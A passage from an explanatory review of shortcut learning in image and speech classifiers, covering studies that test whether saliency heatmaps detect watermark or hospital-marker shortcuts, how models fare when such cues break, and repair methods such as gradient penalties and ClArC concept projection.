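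The watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance in all three settings, although the average ratios for cats and dogs ranged from 1.2 to 3.2. Without the watermark, the same area received about average importance. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained at most 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

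The unmarked pictures provide another test. Because the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence indicates a cat as reliably as its presence indicates a dog, so a network that has learned the shortcut should use that area even when it is empty. But the area's average ratio was only 1.00 to 1.17 for the class-linked networks, compared with 0.97 to 1.08 for the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance scores depend mainly on salience, or how much a feature stands out because of its brightness or sharp edges. They call for re-examining earlier successes, including the horse tag, in which the cue was both informative and conspicuous.

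### Inverted colours and lightness

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, the researchers repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP with the ε rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, as did integrated gradients for the class-linked and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP with the αβ rule still gave it more importance.

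This reversal is partly arithmetic. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's value by an average gradient, and the ε rule does something similar. Suppose the gradient has size 2 at every pixel, ordinary pixels have the value 0.5 and the watermark's pixels have the value 0.9. Ordinary pixels score 1.0 and the watermark's pixels score 1.8. Inverting the colours changes the watermark's value to 0.1 and its score to 0.2, ignoring signs, even if the network's output stays the same. A black baseline hides a black tag for the same reason.

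The second study used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with overall lightness as the cue. In the class-linked set, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The class-linked networks' AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced data, so the shortcut was stronger than in the first study. The researchers then compared the importance assigned to the lightness channel with that assigned to hue and saturation.

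Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. A method that tracked the shortcut would have given lightness more importance in both kinds of picture for the class-linked networks, because dark meant "animal" and light meant "vehicle". Deconvolution gave it slightly more importance in both for those networks and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks.

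### Earlier tests with randomised networks

Researchers had suspected for years that heatmaps might reflect the picture more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests:

- **Random weights:** replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and check whether the heatmap changes.
- **Random labels:** train another network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

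A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores became scrambled almost immediately. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs, but stayed high when they discarded them.

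Adebayo and colleagues showed why even an untrained network can produce heatmaps that look like the output of an edge detector. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring neurons are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active neurons changes at an edge, which changes the gradient, so the edge shows up in the heatmap whatever the filters' weights are.

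Later results vary with the network and the measure. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the random-weights test to a network that recognises apple diseases. Randomising the final classifier lowered the correlation between new and original heatmaps to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME's heatmaps ranked pixels very differently after randomisation but kept much of their visual structure, because LIME divides the picture into patches before running the network. Sarpong and Commey consider the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task.

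Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tests can also reject a good method. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar heatmaps can both be correct. They paired pictures from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the first group. In their examples, the trained network's heatmaps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's highlighted both objects. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave this result, although guided backpropagation had failed the original tests.

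Heatmaps can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least when two prominent objects compete. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, extended this idea to a larger benchmark of 100,000 pictures with objects pasted into scenes, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the first network's accuracy was only 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the second's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should give the dog much more importance in the first network than in the second. Some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant objects as important, and the ranking of methods changed with the measure used.

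### Inputs that help a model without predicting the label

A heatmap can also highlight something that the model does use but that carries no information about the label by itself. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose the label z is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a watermark of varying strength s appears equally often on both. One pixel lies where the watermark covers the animal, and another where it covers plain background:

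x₁ = z + s

x₂ = s

The difference x₁ − x₂ always equals z, whereas x₂ alone doesn't predict the label and x₁ alone is unreliable because the watermark distorts it. For a cat with a watermark of strength 3, x₁ is 2, which looks like a dog, and x₂ is 3, so subtracting gives −1, the correct value for a cat. The best model therefore uses x₂ to remove the watermark's distortion from x₁.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated how common methods score x₂ in a more general version of this problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give it a nonzero score. In the cat example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −3, so the background pixel appears more important than the one with the animal.

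Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an everyday example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Apart from random noise, the blood glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes)

A blood sugar reading of 125 suggests diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but breakfast fully explains it if the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate. For a given reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes as carbohydrate intake rises. Shapley values correctly reflect this, but someone who took them as facts about health might conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that a model might similarly use the background of a photograph to correct for lighting.

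Some methods avoid crediting suppressors by using the data as well as the model. The Pattern method scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the cat-and-dog example, the output is z, which varies independently of x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended this approach to explanations of single predictions, such as LIME's, and reduced false credits on a benchmark with known answers. But Martin and Haufe point out that scoring inputs one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination.

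Much of the disagreement about heatmaps comes from confusing whether the model uses a cue with whether the cue predicts the label. Finding a shortcut requires answering both questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values and argues that the right choice depends on the application.

| | Cue predicts the label | Cue does not predict the label |
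|---|---|---|
| Model uses the cue | Shortcut, if the cue is unrelated to the task | Suppressor, or a reaction to something unfamiliar |
| Model does not use the cue | Spurious correlation that the model ignores | Irrelevant detail |

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which assign importance to suppressors can't identify confounding, because they can't distinguish inputs associated with the label from inputs that aren't. This is a serious limitation for someone who has only the heatmap, but an auditor with the training data can count how often a suspected watermark appears in each class, and then needs the explanation only to establish whether the model uses it. It is also unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes their effect as hard to estimate and likely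 to vary between applications.

### How much the watermark comparison establishes

The same distinction matters for Clark and colleagues' results. The networks trained without watermarks gave the highest ratios, but the watermark did affect their predictions, since their AUROC fell from 0.898 on unmarked pictures to 0.871 on balanced data and 0.847 on class-linked data. Most marked pictures in the class-linked data were dogs, so a watermark that pushed scores towards "dog" should have improved performance there. The drop suggests that it tended to push them towards "cat". The heatmaps may therefore have correctly shown a feature that affected these networks, rather than an irrelevant one, although the networks had not learned it as a shortcut.

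The balanced networks are harder to interpret because their steady performance could mean that they ignored the watermark or that they subtracted it, as in the suppressor example. The researchers had a marked and an unmarked copy of every test picture, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's score and compared that with the heatmap, but they reported only performance over whole test sets.

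The 3% figure also understates the effect of training, because it combines marked pictures with unmarked ones, whose ratios were near 1 regardless of training. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that among marked pictures alone, whether training was class-linked or balanced explains about 10% to 20% of the variation for every method except deconvolution, which gave very different results for cats and dogs. That would still be of little use to an auditor. With the ε rule, an auditor who saw the ratio for one marked dog picture could correctly tell a class-linked network from a balanced one about two times in three at best. Averaging over many pictures would help only if the auditor had another network for comparison.

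Discarding the signs may have removed useful evidence. A class-linked watermark should consistently count towards "dog", while a balanced one should not consistently favour either class. Delzer and Bender ran an experiment in which the strength of a watermark on photographs of faces indicated whether the person was smiling. For one unsmiling face, a signed LRP heatmap showed the mouth counting towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counting against it. Absolute values would have made both look like support. In the random-weights test, the signs also changed first for integrated gradients. It is still unknown whether signed heatmaps would have separated the class-linked networks from the balanced ones.

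Clark and colleagues also left out plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the methods that had passed the 2018 tests, as well as SmoothGrad, LIME, occlusion maps and concept vectors. They used default settings and one kind of small network. Their title's claim that salience, not informativeness, drives explanations is therefore broader than their evidence. But they did show that, for five popular methods, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network learned to associate it with a class. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark with simpler images, similarly found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors at identifying the features that determined the label. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the 2026 study yet.

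### Why removal and insertion tests survive

Clark and colleagues say the horse-tag finding rests on two observations, that LRP highlighted the tag and that the tag was linked to the class. Their results would seriously weaken the finding if that were the only evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the tag out of pictures, which affected the Fisher vector model far more than the neural network. The tag was equally conspicuous in the pictures given to both models, so that can't explain the difference.

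Removal and insertion tests measure the model's output directly, so they don't depend on how a heatmap method distributes importance. Adding or removing a bright logo that the model ignores will not change the output. The tests can also handle suppressors if the researcher edits the whole cue. In the cat-and-dog example, adding a complete watermark raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Changing x₂ alone would alter the output and make the watermark look like a shortcut. Automated tests that delete a few pixels at a time have this problem, and Wilming and colleagues showed that a simple version of such a test assigns importance to the suppressor.

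A changed answer doesn't prove that the model learned the cue in training, because the networks that had never seen a watermark also reacted to one. Pasting in an unfamiliar logo of the same size and brightness would provide a comparison. A learned shortcut should have a larger effect than the new logo and should push pictures of both animals towards the same class.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used a similar comparison to test heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. They deleted the regions each heatmap highlighted and checked whether the detector's score changed more than when they deleted regions highlighted by a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 passed on AI-edited photographs and 8 on fully AI-generated ones. An edge map and a central blob, neither of which used the detector, never passed, so the successful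 heatmaps contained more than edges. Methods that alter parts of the picture did best, as expected in a test based on deletion. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage over the random map, although Grad-CAM had passed the random-weights test.

The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and for that detector no heatmap did better than a random one. Kuturin and colleagues caution that passing their test is only a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation, and that failing it doesn't prove a heatmap is uninformative.

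## Performance on data where the shortcut no longer holds

Editing a cue in one picture shows whether a model uses it, but not how many more mistakes the model will make in a new hospital. To measure that, researchers need data in which the cue no longer predicts the label as it did in training. The link can break in three ways, which affect the watermarked cats and dogs differently:

- **The cue vanishes.** No photograph has a watermark. A model that relied on nothing else would call every animal a cat, so it would be right half the time and wrong about every dog.
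- **The cue becomes uninformative.** Equal shares of dogs and cats have the watermark. The model's mistakes now fall on both animals.
- **The cue reverses.** Most watermarks are on cats, and the model does worse than guessing.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (112,120 X-rays) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396). They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient-care network for external testing. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

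The table gives each network's AUROC for ranking X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored very well on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score is based on comparing X-rays with pneumonia to X-rays without it. By a rough calculation from the pneumonia rates, 73% of these comparisons pair a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia with an NIH X-ray without it, and a network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.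 This cue doesn't help within a single hospital because it is the same for every patient.

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
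|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set also helps estimate how much the shortcut reduced performance at Indiana. In the top row, the score drops by 0.258 between the training hospitals and Indiana, but 0.160 of that drop comes from the shortcut inflating the internal score above the balanced network's 0.739. At Indiana, the score is only 0.091 below the balanced network's. Even that difference is uncertain, because Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

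A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The researchers made activation maps for this network, using an older method related to Grad-CAM that divides each X-ray into 49 regions. The maps highlighted the corners, especially where technicians had placed a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left many other clues.

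Zech and colleagues' maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia, so they show only that the hospital is easy to recognise. People often retell this kind of finding as Delzer and Bender do, describing a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital markers instead of the lungs. The better evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on the hospital's identity comes from the five training sets.

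A model meant for one hospital can have the same problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

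### COVID-19 datasets with one source per label

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, but many early COVID-19 datasets took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of model researchers were training on such data.

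DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset combined the 112,120 X-rays from NIH with 408 positive ones from a GitHub repository of images collected from publications and websites. The second was meant to be more uniform. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different repositories and periods. On held-out X-rays from the training sources, the models' AUROCs were 0.995 and 0.992. On the other dataset, they fell to 0.70 and 0.76. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost about half of their apparent skill.

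The researchers made their heatmaps by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, all COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The letters differed in style between the positive and negative sources, and the edges probably reflected how patients had stood.

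The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the transformed X-rays to the opposite class.

They then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray by hand. For the negative patient, this raised the model's estimated chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. For the positive patient, the estimate fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model would still have classified the X-ray as positive. The marker clearly affected the model's output, but one pair of X-rays isn't enough to estimate how many patients it would misdiagnose.

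The researchers then audited hundreds of variants of the model. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they found that the results depended heavily on the choice of data and little on the architecture. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

### A watermark that comes to mean "fake"

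None of the hospital tests isolates one cue, because hospitals differ in many ways. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) could change only one cue. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output so that others can identify it as synthetic. A deepfake detector trained on marked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech can learn to detect the watermark instead of the signs of synthesis.

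The researchers trained one detector on a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, and another on the same clips with a watermark added to every fake. They measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

| Test clips with the watermark | The cue | Trained without watermarks | Trained with marked fakes |
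|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | Holds | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | Vanishes | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| All | Becomes uninformative | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| Real speech only | Reverses | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The detector with the shortcut appeared almost perfect as long as the cue held and did much worse than guessing when the cue reversed. The performance of the detector without the shortcut changed little from row to row, so the watermark was not simply damaging the recordings. Two other detector designs gave the same pattern.

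The type of mistake also depended on how the link between the watermark and fake speech was broken. When the watermark was removed, the detector missed 80% of the fakes, compared with 37% for the detector trained without watermarks. When real speech had the watermark, it flagged 58% of genuine recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. It flagged the same 58% when every clip had the watermark, although the equal error rate for that test looks mild. That rate is calculated with a threshold chosen to suit the new data, so a company that kept the old threshold would still flag more than half of its genuine speakers as fake.

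Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector. Adding the same watermark to 100 genuine English recordings raised the number it wrongly flagged as fake from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. The detector flagged none of the recordings when they carried a different watermark, which the researchers had no reason to think was in the training data. It still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark, presumably because it had also learned real signs of synthesis.

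The repair was simple because the researchers knew the cue was the watermark. They trained a detector on the original clips plus a watermarked copy of every clip, real and fake. Its equal error rate on unmarked clips was 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks, and adding the watermark to real speech changed its false-alarm rate by less than one point. On two outside collections, it also regained the roughly nine points lost to the shortcut.

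### Two scanners of the same model

An attacker can deliberately reverse the link between a watermark and a label, but in medicine a reversal is more likely to come from which patients are scanned where. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. The images, taken with two scanners of the same model, showed the calves of 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease.

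The scanners left different traces, including streaks from broken sensors and rings of electrical noise. The researchers removed as much of this as they could, but a network still identified the scanner perfectly. Even with only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was 0.98. The disease was much harder to recognise, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

They then selected training and test sets in which the link between scanner and disease varied in strength. They measured this link with the phi coefficient, whose size ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). With groups of equal size, a value of 0.5 could mean that one scanner imaged 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people.

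A model trained with a link of 0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger link. Its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed, while that of a model trained without a link stayed stable. The first model also correctly cleared 50 percentage points more of the healthy people on one scanner than on the other (95% confidence interval 19 to 75 points), a difference not visible in the average. Some bias was already present with a link of 0.25, a level that could easily arise by chance in a small study.

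A variant of Grad-CAM showed that the models' focus shifted as the training link grew stronger. Without a link, they focused on the middle of the image, where the disease should show. With stronger links, their focus spread to noisy areas deep in the tissue and above the skin, and with a perfect link it settled on an arc-shaped pattern of electrical noise. This is better support than a single heatmap because the researchers controlled the link and could see the maps change with it. However, the two scanners were different versions of the same model, so two identical scanners might be harder to tell apart.

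### Why external tests can't name the cue

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 that Zech and colleagues reported doesn't by itself show whether the metal token, the image processing or something else caused it. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, averaging 63 years compared with 47 at NIH and 50 at Indiana, and most had been too ill to go to the radiology department. The labels differed as well, because the software used to label Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

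A model's performance can fall even within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic. A shortcut might explain the drop, but so might changes in the disease or the patients, or the way the researchers happened to divide the data.

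DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out some other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much accuracy, so the network's size was not the cause. The positive X-rays in Valencia might also have shown fewer signs of disease, because their labels came from a laboratory test. To check this, the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Shortcuts are therefore the most likely explanation, but only the heatmaps and edits suggested which ones.

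An external test can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut still predicts the label in the new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If men were more likely to be infected in both, a model could use sex as a cue and still score well on the external test. The researchers therefore think that even the external scores of 0.70 and 0.76 overstate how well the models detected the disease itself.

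Zech and colleagues give a more troubling example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube. A model that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who need it most. To expose this failure, a tester would have to suspect that the model relies on tubes and then choose X-rays of untreated patients.

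### Why explanations can't size the loss

The opposite limitation is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on images where the cue agrees with the label, *b* its accuracy where they conflict, and *s* the share of images where they agree. Then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a model's accuracy is *a* on images where the cue agrees with the label and *b* on images where it conflicts, then changing the share of agreeing images from *s* to *s′* lowers overall accuracy by (*s* − *s′*) × (*a* − *b*), provided nothing else changes. For example, if *a* is 95%, *b* is 55% and the cue agrees with the label in 80% of the training images, accuracy is 87% on data with the same proportions. It falls to 75% if the cue becomes uninformative and to 63% if the proportions reverse. If the cue marks dogs and disappears from a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs,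 average accuracy is also 75%, but it is 95% on cats and 55% on dogs.

A heatmap may suggest that *a* is larger than *b*, but not by how much. It can't show s′, which depends on where the model is used next. The heatmap for a given X-ray is the same whether the link holds or reverses at the next hospital.

According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Both started from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The second was then trained on simulated diffraction patterns, and finally both were trained on the same 250 real ones. They were about equally accurate on conventional tests, but attention maps and robustness tests indicated that the first relied on background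 texture and pixel noise, while the second used the diffraction peaks, which reflect the crystal structure. The maps give a good reason to distrust the first network, since a different instrument would probably produce different noise, but they do not measure how far its accuracy would fall.

Weak signals are also easy to mistake for noise. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Grad-CAM indicated that a network relied on an area of a diffraction pattern that looked empty instead of the bright spots. When the researchers displayed all the spots at equal brightness, they found faint ones in that area. Someone who had looked only at the original image might have wrongly reported a shortcut.

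### Looking for risky cues before training

Some researchers check the data before anyone trains a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. The name refers to an attribute's detectability and utility, terms that Bender and colleagues also use. They resemble Hermann and colleagues' availability (how easily a model can pick up a cue) and predictivity (how well the cue predicts the label). An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has both detectability and utility. In the photoacoustic images, the scanner was always detectable, but it had no utility when every scanner had imaged the same proportion of patients.

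In a collection of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes. Image size can identify the clinic an image came from. In a set of health records, the riskiest attribute was the doctor's clinical specialty, which ranked above the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An auditor who started with demographic attributes might not have thought of any of these.

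*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests COVID-19 X-ray datasets for one shortcut at a time, using "detective" models that each respond to a single named cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, its cue predicts the label. By this test, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

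Such checks can help in choosing external tests, because they show which links should be absent from a new dataset. But they cover only the attributes that someone has thought to record or name. For example, nobody would have listed Mount Sinai's inverted colours before Zech and colleagues looked through the X-rays by hand.

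## Trials of repairs guided by explanations

A repair can test whether an explanation has correctly identified a model's shortcut. If it has, removing the model's reliance on that cue should raise its accuracy on data where the cue is absent or reversed. Müller and Debus repaired their deepfake detector by putting the watermark on both real and fake speech, but they knew the cue from the start, which made the repair easier than it is when an explanation is the only guide.

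Some changes to training make a model more robust regardless of which cue they target. An improvement therefore supports the diagnosis only if a repair targeting a different cue would have helped less.

### Turning down suspect regions

Achara and colleagues made this comparison with OSCAR, which maps the regions where a hair-colour model's heatmaps agree with those of a gender model. Without retraining the hair-colour model, they scaled its features by one factor in the gender-related regions and by another in the hair-related regions, just before the network averages those features over the whole image. They then repeated the procedure with the map's values shuffled across positions.

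The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and attribute (such as blond men) the model handles worst.

| Network and images | Before | OSCAR map | Shuffled maps (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

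The locations clearly mattered for ResNet50 on faces, but the result for InceptionV3 was only about one standard deviation above the shuffled average. The X-ray models gained little or nothing, perhaps because fluid around the lungs appears in different places, so one fixed map can't target it well.

Even the large gain doesn't fully confirm the diagnosis. The procedure could amplify the hair as well as suppress the rest of the face, and the comparison with shuffled maps doesn't show which change helped. Achara and colleagues also chose the two factors using three quarters of a balanced test set and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter. Someone repairing a real model may have no balanced data for choosing them.

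### Penalising gradients in irrelevant regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the correction into training. A person marks the parts of a training input that should not matter, which gives a mask A with the value 1 in those places and 0 elsewhere. For one training example, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

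Here y is the correct label, ŷ holds the model's predicted probabilities for each class k, and θ holds its weights. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the marked parts of the input, and the third is a standard penalty on large weights.

In the toy model, whose "dog" score is x₁ + 3x₂, a mask over the watermark x₂ adds 3² × λ₁, or 9λ₁, to the loss if the penalty applies directly to the score's gradient. Reducing the watermark's weight from 3 to 1 cuts this to λ₁, while the animal's weight adds no penalty. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients in the relevant regions, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

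One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares masked, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

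The researchers had planted the squares, so they knew what to mask. They also tried a version that doesn't need a person to supply masks. It trains a model, masks the places where that model's gradients are largest, and trains another model that has to learn a different rule. On the digits, a single repetition restored normal accuracy. But some later models used the squares again, so a person would still have to compare the models and choose one.

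Masking a small part of the dataset can be enough. In a test with tiny coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer, and the network consistently learned the same one. Masking that rule in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

A mask marks regions of an image, so it suits a watermark better than a tint or a person's gender. Anders and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a penalty might clean up the attribution map without changing what the model uses. Other researchers have shown that a model can be altered to produce almost any attribution map while its predictions stay the same. Only accuracy on changed data can show whether the model has stopped using the shortcut.

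### Projecting out a concept vector

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues introduced, works on a network's internal activations. This allows it to target cues with no fixed place in the image. The projective version, P-ClArC, has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for pictures of one class, some with the artifact and some without.
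2. Compute a concept vector v of length 1 that points towards the activations with the artifact.
3. Compute z, the average activations of the pictures without the artifact.
4. Insert a new step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a of every picture with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and vvᵀa is the part of a that lies along v. The formula replaces that part with the amount found in an average clean picture.

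For example, suppose the watermark vector v is (0.6, 0.8) and clean pictures have an average component of 0.6 along it. A watermarked picture with activations (2, 3) has a component of 3.6 along v, so the formula subtracts 3v, which leaves (0.2, 0.6) and reduces the component to 0.6. A clean picture with activations (1, 0) already has a component of 0.6 and doesn't change.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) does the opposite. It adds the artifact to pictures from every class and continues training, so that the artifact no longer indicates one class. Delzer and Bender also describe a later variant, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which combines the concept vector with a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues:

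penalty = (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here f gives the class scores and m specifies which classes to correct. Further training with this penalty makes the scores less sensitive to movement along v.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on the mannequin heads in ImageNet's "stole" class. When they added the mannequin vector to the network's activations, P-ClArC's projection brought the average score for the correct class back to within 0.04 of its original value. But this test is partly circular, because the projection removes the same vector the researchers had added. Their experiment with coloured digits is more informative, since they coloured the digits themselves. P-ClArC improved accuracy on coloured digits, whereas projecting out a random direction badly damaged it.

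Researchers tested A-ClArC by pasting real artifacts onto test pictures. With the jigsaw pattern, the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50%, while the accuracy of a network given the same amount of extra training without the repair still fell sharply. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese-character watermark on cartons. It made almost no difference for the watermark on garbage trucks, because that watermark had barely affected the original network.

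### Useful information that a projection removes

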